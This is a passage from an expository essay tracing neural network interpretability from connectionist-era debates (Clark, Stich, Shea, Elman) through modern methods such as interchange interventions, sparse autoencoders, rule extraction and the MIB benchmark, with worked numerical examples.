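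Clark also proposed a way to identify which belief causes an action without finding a separate part for each belief. A belief is a cause if the person would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur.

In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich answered with the Clouseau example. If Clouseau actually reasoned from the belief about the train, he might still have reached the same conclusion without it by remembering that the hotel was closed. The belief would then fail Clark's test even though it caused his conclusion.

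Duplicate hidden units make skeletonization misleading in the same way, since removing either one barely changes the output. A researcher can record the units' activities and see whether both were on. But if a network stores beliefs in overlapping weights, no belief has a separate activity to record, so Stich's objection is stronger.

In the later paper *Dealing in Futures*, Clark relied less on finding discrete states inside a network and thought it unrealistic to expect regions of a single network's hidden states to encode familiar beliefs. On this view, saying that someone believes something describes a broad set of skills, which may depend on many networks, each handling an unfamiliar fragment of the task. Everyday psychology can then be correct even if nobody finds beliefs inside the head. But this defence doesn't help anyone trying to decompose a network, because it makes the truth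 about beliefs independent of how the network is divided.

Others questioned the inference from networks to the non-existence of beliefs. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compared it to concluding that tables do not exist because quantum physics does not support our everyday view of them. Stich himself came to doubt the inference. Everyday psychology may make many false claims about beliefs that do exist, as early astronomers did about the planets. These doubts concern what would follow if networks like Network A had no discrete stored beliefs, and they do not show that such networks have any.

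### Whether clusters cause anything

The hidden state and the outgoing weights together determine the output. Knowing that the state belongs to a cluster adds nothing to the calculation, so the cluster may seem to play no causal role.

This objection is too broad. It would also deny the hidden state any causal role, because the voltages in the computer that simulates the network fix the output too. It is better to judge a cluster by what it lets us predict about other cases. Suppose a vending machine accepts any coin weighing between 7.0 and 7.2 grams. The machine accepts a coin of 7.13 grams because of its weight, but the range is a more useful explanation, because it also lets us predict that the machine will accept a coin of 7.05 grams and reject one of 7.3 grams. A cluster explains an output in the same way if moving the hidden state within the cluster leaves the output unchanged and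 moving it to another cluster changes the output as expected.

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, gave the most detailed argument that clusters meet a requirement of this kind. He proposed that the basic bearers of meaning in a hidden layer are clusters of hidden states, not the activities of single units. His reason was that hidden states close to one another give the next layer similar inputs. For an output unit with weights V, the difference between the total inputs from two hidden states h and h′ is limited by

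|V·h − V·h′| ≤ ‖V‖ · ‖h − h′‖

where ‖V‖ is the length of the list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. The limit is only useful if the weights are small compared with the distances between clusters. Suppose that an output unit with no bias has weights of 10 and −10 from two hidden units:

| Pair of hidden states | Distance | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) | 0.14 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
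| (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1) | 1.13 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Cluster analysis would merge the first pair and separate the second, the reverse of what the output unit does. Shea accepted that the next layer can bring distant states together, but the first pair is a problem for his claim that this layer treats nearby states alike. Bullinaria's reading network had this difficulty in practice. Its hidden state for "give" clustered with the one for "gibe", although the network pronounced both words correctly.

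Shea's proposal does better at explaining why networks can handle new inputs. A network should answer a new input correctly if the input produces a state in a cluster that formed during training and shares the property that matters for the task with the training inputs in that cluster. The shared property explains the success in a way that a list of weights would not. The proposal can also be tested, because new inputs whose states fall in the wrong cluster should produce particular mistakes.

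Even a cluster that passed every such test would not be a stored belief, because the network is in that cluster only while it processes a suitable input. Both Clark and Ramsey et al. could therefore be right, since a network may have discrete states during processing but no discrete parts that store what it knows. Whether clusters are causes matters mainly for decomposition, because it determines whether later layers use a cluster or it is only a pattern the researcher noticed.

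### Whether a trained network is a theory

In psychology, the dispute was about whether building a network explains anything. Michael McCloskey (1991) argued that a trained network is not yet a theory of the ability it simulates. A network that reads aloud much as people do shows that some set of weights is enough for the task. But unless researchers can say which features of the network produce its behaviour, it is just another reader that they do not understand. McCloskey thought that networks could still be useful in the way animal models are, because researchers can study them more freely than people.

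Clark argued in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* that the theory can come after the training. Cognitive scientists had usually started with a competence model, which describes the abstract structure of a solution without specifying a particular algorithm, and then written a program to carry it out. Connectionists could train the network first and look for the abstract description in the result. The psychologist Mark Seidenberg (1993) also defended connectionist models as a route to explanatory theories. Goldsmith (1998), responding to a later critic, remarked that many of the same points had come up before, and asked whether researchers should really give up distributed models for more transparent local ones.

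In *What Connectionist Models Learn*, Stephen Hanson and David Burr (1990) argued that the distinctive value of these models is in letting researchers study how learning and representation affect each other. On this view, researchers can state what a network has learned by describing its representations, such as the groups into which it sorts its inputs.

That requires some agreement on what counts as a representation. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by Clark, complained that connectionists rarely said what they meant by the term. A network's hidden state for a pattern changes gradually during training, so if that state represents the pattern, it is unclear when it begins to do so. It is also unclear when, if ever, the network misrepresents something. Stich reported William Ramsey's suspicion that the word "representation" served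 no real purpose in connectionist theories. Shea later developed an account partly to explain what counts as a representation.

A description of a network's representations can also be correct without explaining its mechanism. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, reconsidered Elman's cluster analyses in light of work by Steven Finch and Nick Chater, who had derived linguistic categories from the statistics of text. If counting which words occur near one another can separate nouns from verbs without a network, then finding nouns and verbs in a network's hidden states is better evidence about the text than about how the network makes predictions. Elman's tree is therefore useful support for a theory of what can be learned from word order, but it does not provide the account McCloskey demanded of how the network works.

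The analysis of networks that learned to count comes much closer to decomposing them, because it explains both why they succeeded on strings slightly longer than those in training and why they were hard to train.

Even a complete explanation of a network would not automatically apply to people. Stich distinguished a modest reading, on which the trained network works somewhat as people do "at an appropriate level of abstraction", from a stronger one, on which its training also resembles human learning. The modest reading still requires someone to specify that level, and analyzing the network after training is the obvious way to find it. Berkeley, in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, argued that a common philosophical justification for drawing conclusions about biological systems from networks does not apply to networks trained by backpropagation.

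### Applying the three categories

Most of the period's methods found parts of representations, but found parts of mechanisms mainly in networks that were very small or whose designers had given the units separate functions.

| Method | Parts of the representation | Parts of the mechanism | Category supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading single units | Generation, nationality and logical connectives | Two comparisons in the symmetry network, but few operations in the others | Complex localization for the symmetry network, undecided for the others |
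| Clustering | Vowels and consonants, and classes of words | None | Undecided |
| Principal components | Directions for number, a word's role and clause depth | None that anyone tested by intervention | Undecided |
| Contributions and relevance | Groups of inputs that units help to distinguish | One unit for a rule and one for its exception in a tiny network, but no single responsible unit in Bullinaria's large one | Complex localization in the tiny network, closer to an integrated system in the large one |
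| Rules from weights | The condition that each unit detects | One operation per unit | Complex localization, which KBANN built in and a few small networks learned |
| Decision trees and interval proofs | None | None | None, since they describe behaviour |
| Automata | Regions of hidden states | Transitions that the whole network carries out together | Integrated at the level of units, even if the states are real |

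"Undecided" means the evidence fits both complex localization and an integrated system. For example, the second principal component in Elman's network might have carried the subject's number to the main verb as a separable operation, or its effect might have depended on many other directions.

None of the methods supports assigning a whole ability to one part of a network. The closest cases are units with labels such as "family 5" in Piercey and Dawson's kinship network, but the researchers argued that even this unit depends on another.

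Automata are hard to classify because they divide a network's activity by state rather than by component. In a network that robustly tracks whether it has read an odd number of 1s, the hidden states fall into two real regions, one for odd and one for even, and moving the network from one to the other would change its later answers. But the same units and weights carry out every transition, so the network has no separate parts for "odd" and "even".

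The counting networks are also a borderline case. In the network that learned aⁿbⁿcⁿ, one direction in the hidden states tracks the number of a's and another tracks the number of b's, which looks like complex localization in directions instead of units. The explanation of the aⁿbⁿ network, however, depends mostly on how quickly the whole hidden state approaches or leaves a fixed point. Silberstein and Chemero argue that when explanations involve neither localization nor decomposition, philosophers must either stretch the idea of a mechanism to include them or accept that some good explanations in biology are not mechanistic. The same choice arises for the aⁿbⁿ network, even though it has only two hidden units and researchers understand it well enough to predict where it will fail.

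## What later interpretability research kept, changed and left out

Few of the researchers who studied the internals of much larger networks in the 2010s started from the connectionist analyses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern work to 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualized what the filters of an image network had learned to detect. By 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues were examining single units of recurrent networks by hand, and they found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

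### Who cited the earlier work

According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in work on image networks, to distinguish the study of circuits from heat maps that mark important pixels. When the mechanistic interpretability group turned to language models in 2021, other researchers had already been publishing analyses of hidden states since 2016. Some of them complained that the newcomers kept reinventing their tools, and Yonatan Belinkov said that one paper left out about five years of work on its topic. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the newcomers' reply that detailed mechanistic explanations offered deeper insight. Critics within the AI safety community made similar complaints, though others there thought "reinventing" was too strong a word for some cases.

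Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the reading lists on language models in popular tutorials often start with papers from 2021 or 2022. Even work only a few years old can be miscredited. One well-known guide attributed activation patching, a method of replacing a network's internal activations, to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

This dispute concerned work from the late 2010s. Saphra and Wiegreffe's own history of language-network analysis starts in 2016, so it omits Elman, who applied clustering and PCA to word-predicting networks 25 years earlier.

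Recent reviews differ in which early work they cite. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites Hinton (1981), Smolensky (1986), and Mozer and Smolensky's work on removing units. Its reference list has no entry with Sanger, Giles or Andrews as first author, so it omits the main early papers on contribution analysis, automaton extraction and the classification of rule-extraction methods. Barez and colleagues include Hinton's family trees, Elman's use of PCA, and Giles and Omlin's automata in the field's history. They also compare the search for circuits in language models with automaton extraction, but they claim only a resemblance.

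Sparse autoencoders have the clearest direct ancestry. Barez and colleagues trace them to sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in 1996 and Michael Lewicki and Terrence Sejnowski, the co-author of NETtalk, developed further in 2000. Sparse coding dates from the same period as hidden-unit analysis but came from a different line of research, on how to represent images and other signals efficiently. Rule extraction also has a continuous literature, and Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues cited the 1995 survey when they wrote rules for attention features.

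Contribution analysis looks more like a rediscovery, since Melander and colleagues do not cite the early papers on it. They may still have known those papers, but anyone trying to estimate a unit's effect with little computation would get a similar formula from the chain rule.

Researchers also had to rediscover the need to test untrained networks. Elman had printed Plate's warning about this in 1990. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that by 2018 and 2019, researchers were finding that many probes (classifiers trained to read a property from hidden states) seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained representations. The comparisons of sparse autoencoders on trained and random transformers followed in 2025.

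### Swapping parts of hidden states

The largest change in method is that researchers are now expected to alter a network's internal state and observe the result. Connectionists also damaged their networks, but usually for other purposes. Mozer and Smolensky removed units to make networks smaller, and Bullinaria damaged his reading network to imitate dyslexia. Shultz and his colleagues proposed removing units to check what their components did, but reported no such test.

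An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on both, copies part of the hidden state from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. The four hidden states used earlier to explain PCA can show what this adds. Component 1 separated nouns from verbs, component 2 separated singular from plural, and an output unit with weights of 10 and −10 came on for singular words. Suppose that the base is "boy" and the source is "see", a plural verb:

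| Change to the hidden state for "boy" | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.9, 0.7) | 0.88 |
| Copy component 1 from "see" | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.88 |
| Copy component 2 from "see" | (0.7, 0.9) | 0.12 |
| Set component 2 to its average | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.50 |

Copying component 1 has no effect on the output, despite its large variance. Lesioning component 2 (last row) shows that the output depends on it, but only makes the output ambiguous between singular and plural. Copying component 2's value from a plural word switches the answer to plural, which is much better evidence that the component represents grammatical number.

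A lesion can also put a network into a state that never arises in normal use. Interchange instead replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give the usual argument for interchange, which is that it sets each component only to a value that some real input would produce. But the copied value and the values left unchanged may never occur together, so interchange can have the same problem.

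In the stricter form of the test, the researcher first writes down an algorithm with named variables and predicts what each swap should do. For Elman's relative-clause network, the algorithm might store the subject's number and use it to choose the form of the main verb. After "boy who boys chase", it would choose a singular verb, but changing the stored value to plural would make it choose a plural one. To test this, the researcher would copy component 2 from the run on "boys who boys chase" into the run on "boy who boys chase" after the last word. The component would pass if the network still predicted a verb, but now a plural one, and if this held for many such pairs of sentences, with other nouns and longer clauses. If the swap failed, the number might be spread over several components, or component 2 might vary with the number without affecting the verb.

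Clusters are harder to test. An SRN keeps no record of the past except its hidden state, so copying the whole state from one run into another would make the network continue exactly as it did in the first run, whether or not the clusters mattered. To test Elman's tree of word classes, a researcher could take the hidden state after a verb that requires an object, subtract the cluster centre for such verbs, and add the cluster centre for verbs that never take an object. If the clusters mattered, the network should stop predicting an object and predict words that can begin a sentence.

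Researchers no longer have to choose the component by eye. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find directions that, when swapped, produce the outputs a proposed algorithm predicts. In the four-word example, it would find component 2, because it selects directions by the effects of swapping them, not by their variance. But researchers must specify the algorithm in advance. They could use DAS to test whether Elman's network stored the subject's number, but it would not have led them to clause depth unless they had already thought of it.

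### Dictionaries larger than the hidden layer

PCA gives a network with 70 hidden units at most 70 components, all at right angles to one another. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, then, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, PCA cannot find them all. An SAE can have many more directions than the hidden layer has units, which makes its dictionary "overcomplete". In its basic form it computes

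f = r(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Here h is the hidden state and r replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f says how active each feature is, and each column of W_d is the direction for one feature. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the error in reconstructing the hidden state. The second penalizes activity so that only a few features are active for any one input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

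Suppose that two hidden units have to represent three features, one at a time. The hidden states can lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

| Active feature | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) |

If the features are equally common, both units have a variance of 0.5 and their covariance is zero, so PCA does not determine a unique pair of axes. No pair could give each of the three features its own axis.

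A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can use the three states as its encoder and decoder directions, with all biases at zero. For state A, the encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative numbers to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder then returns (1, 0), the original state. The same procedure recovers B and C.

This depends on the features rarely occurring together. If A and B are both present and their states add, the SAE receives (0.5, 0.87) and outputs half strength for each. If all three are present, the sum is (0, 0), the same as if none were.

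The connectionists may have had little need for an overcomplete dictionary. Elman's relative-clause network had 70 hidden units and a vocabulary of 23 words, so it probably had enough units to represent every distinction it needed. The case for an overcomplete dictionary depends on the superposition hypothesis, and it gets stronger as the number of things to represent grows relative to the number of units.

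Researchers using SAEs still have to choose the dictionary's size, as Omlin and Giles had to choose the number of intervals for each hidden unit. Among the known problems, Barez and colleagues list feature splitting, in which a single feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Like PCA, an SAE of this kind ignores the weights that lead from the hidden state to the output.

### Rule extraction in deep networks

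*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers that describe 81 methods. The first dates from 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s. The number then fell, possibly because interest in neural networks declined, but it has risen again in recent years. Most of the methods were designed for networks with no more than three hidden layers.

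Decompositional methods scale poorly with network depth because they have to combine the rules for separate units into rules about the inputs. Suppose each unit has five rules that can turn it on, and each rule has three conditions. In the first hidden layer, these conditions refer to inputs. In the second, each condition refers to a unit with five rules of its own, so a single unit expands into 5 × 5³ = 625 rules about the inputs. In the third, it expands into 5 × 625³, or about 1.2 billion, counting duplicates. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe attempts to control this growth. DeepRED fits decision trees to the units of each layer and merges the results, but its running time can still grow exponentially with depth. A later method, ECLAIRE, aims to avoid that.

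A faster algorithm would not help if single units do not correspond to meaningful concepts. El Mekkaoui and colleagues object that the right intermediate terms in a distributed representation might be patterns over groups of units.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues apply four requirements that Thrun had proposed and conclude that surrogates are the most suitable methods for deep networks. Two of the requirements are that a method should work with any architecture and that its rules should be correct. Surrogates easily meet the first but don't guarantee the second, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues accept that a surrogate is only an approximation.

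Methods that score each input's importance have scaled better, and they also have precedents. In 1990 Baba, Enbutu and Yoda proposed a "causal index", which multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and adds up the products. If an input reaches the output through two hidden units, with weights of 2 and 3 on one path and −1 and 4 on the other, the index is 6 − 4 = 2. The positive sign supports a rule such as "if this input is large, the output is large". Because the index leaves out the units' activities, it is the same for every input pattern. Current attribution methods usually explain one prediction at a time. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that most of them do not show how the important inputs combine, which a rule would show.

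As networks grew, researchers gave up different parts of the original aim of explaining a whole network through its hidden units. Surrogate models leave out the hidden units, while circuit research usually explains only one narrow task at a time.

### Evaluation on shared benchmarks

Researchers in the 1990s shared some test problems. Towell and Shavlik, Alexander and Mozer, and Craven all used DNA promoters, and those extracting automata from networks used the Tomita languages. But researchers mostly measured accuracy on the task or agreement with the network's answers, and they had no common test for clustering, PCA or contribution analysis.

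MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, is an attempt to provide a common test of interpretability methods for language models. It has four tasks: arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and choosing the right name to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Each input comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, whose activations are swapped in, so that competing methods can be compared on the same experiment. The choice of counterfactual partly defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, for example, the network only has to rank the right name above a random name.

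One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. The researcher keeps the connections in a proposed circuit, replaces the rest with their values from the counterfactual input, and measures the difference m between the network's scores for two answers. The circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where "full" is the intact network and "empty" is the network with everything replaced. If m is 4 for the full network, −4 for the empty one and 2 for the circuit, f is 6/8, or 0.75. The 1990s measure of fidelity compared the network with a separate set of rules, whereas faithfulness tests part of the network itself.

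Faithfulness can also exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer might reach m = 6, which gives 1.25. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, each calculated over circuits ranging from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. One rewards high faithfulness, so it favours circuits that do the task well. The other penalizes any distance from 1, so it favours circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour, including the effects of its counterproductive parts. Zhou's two purposes for rule extraction differ in much the same way.

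In tests by Mueller and colleagues, the methods that did best at finding circuits either estimated each component's effect from gradients, as Mozer and Smolensky did, or learned by optimization which components to keep. Mueller and colleagues also included a network trained to use a known circuit, so they could check each proposed connection directly. Tests from the 1990s, such as the MONKS problems, specified the correct rule for the task but usually not how the network computed it.

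In the second track, methods must locate a variable in the hidden state, such as a concept the task requires, and are tested by interchange. DAS did best. SAE features did no better than the raw dimensions of the hidden states, which is a poor result for a method meant to replace single units. The comparison is somewhat unequal, since DAS is trained on the variable and SAEs learn their features without supervision. The result also covers only four tasks and a few models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that SAEs are useless for discovering variables nobody has thought of.

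Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both helped to find circuits. Methods with nonlinear mappings brought substantial gains in locating variables. Those gains are harder to interpret because a sufficiently flexible mapping can match a network to almost any algorithm, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* had shown. Testing on new examples gives some protection, and MIB's private test set for the task of choosing a name uses names that are not in the public data.

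### A connectionist proposal returns

Two papers from 2026 take up a connectionist idea about how a network might represent structure. In a tensor product representation, which Smolensky proposed, each item (a filler) combines with its position (a role) by multiplication. Suppose that the fillers are boy = (1, 0) and dog = (0, 1), and the roles are subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). Multiplying every entry of a filler by every entry of its role gives four numbers, and the network adds these up over the words:

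| Sentence | First noun in its role | Second noun in its role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy chases dog | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Dog chases boy | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 1) |

"Boy chases dog" and "dog chases boy" contain the same words but produce different states. To find the subject, one takes each pair of numbers in the state in turn, multiplies it by the subject role, adds the two products and halves the total. This gives (1, 0), or "boy", for the first sentence and (0, 1), or "dog", for the second. No single unit stands for "boy" or for "subject".

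Elman had found that "boy" produced different hidden states as subject and as object, but his plots did not show how the network combined the word with its role. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that products of fillers (such as "boy") and roles (such as subject) are, in many cases, among the units that causally influence a network's behaviour. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) connects this filler–role structure with current interpretability methods. The connection is mathematically plausible because, when the role is fixed, the product depends linearly on the filler. A method that looks for directions could therefore find one for "boy as subject" and another for "boy as object" without revealing that they share a filler.
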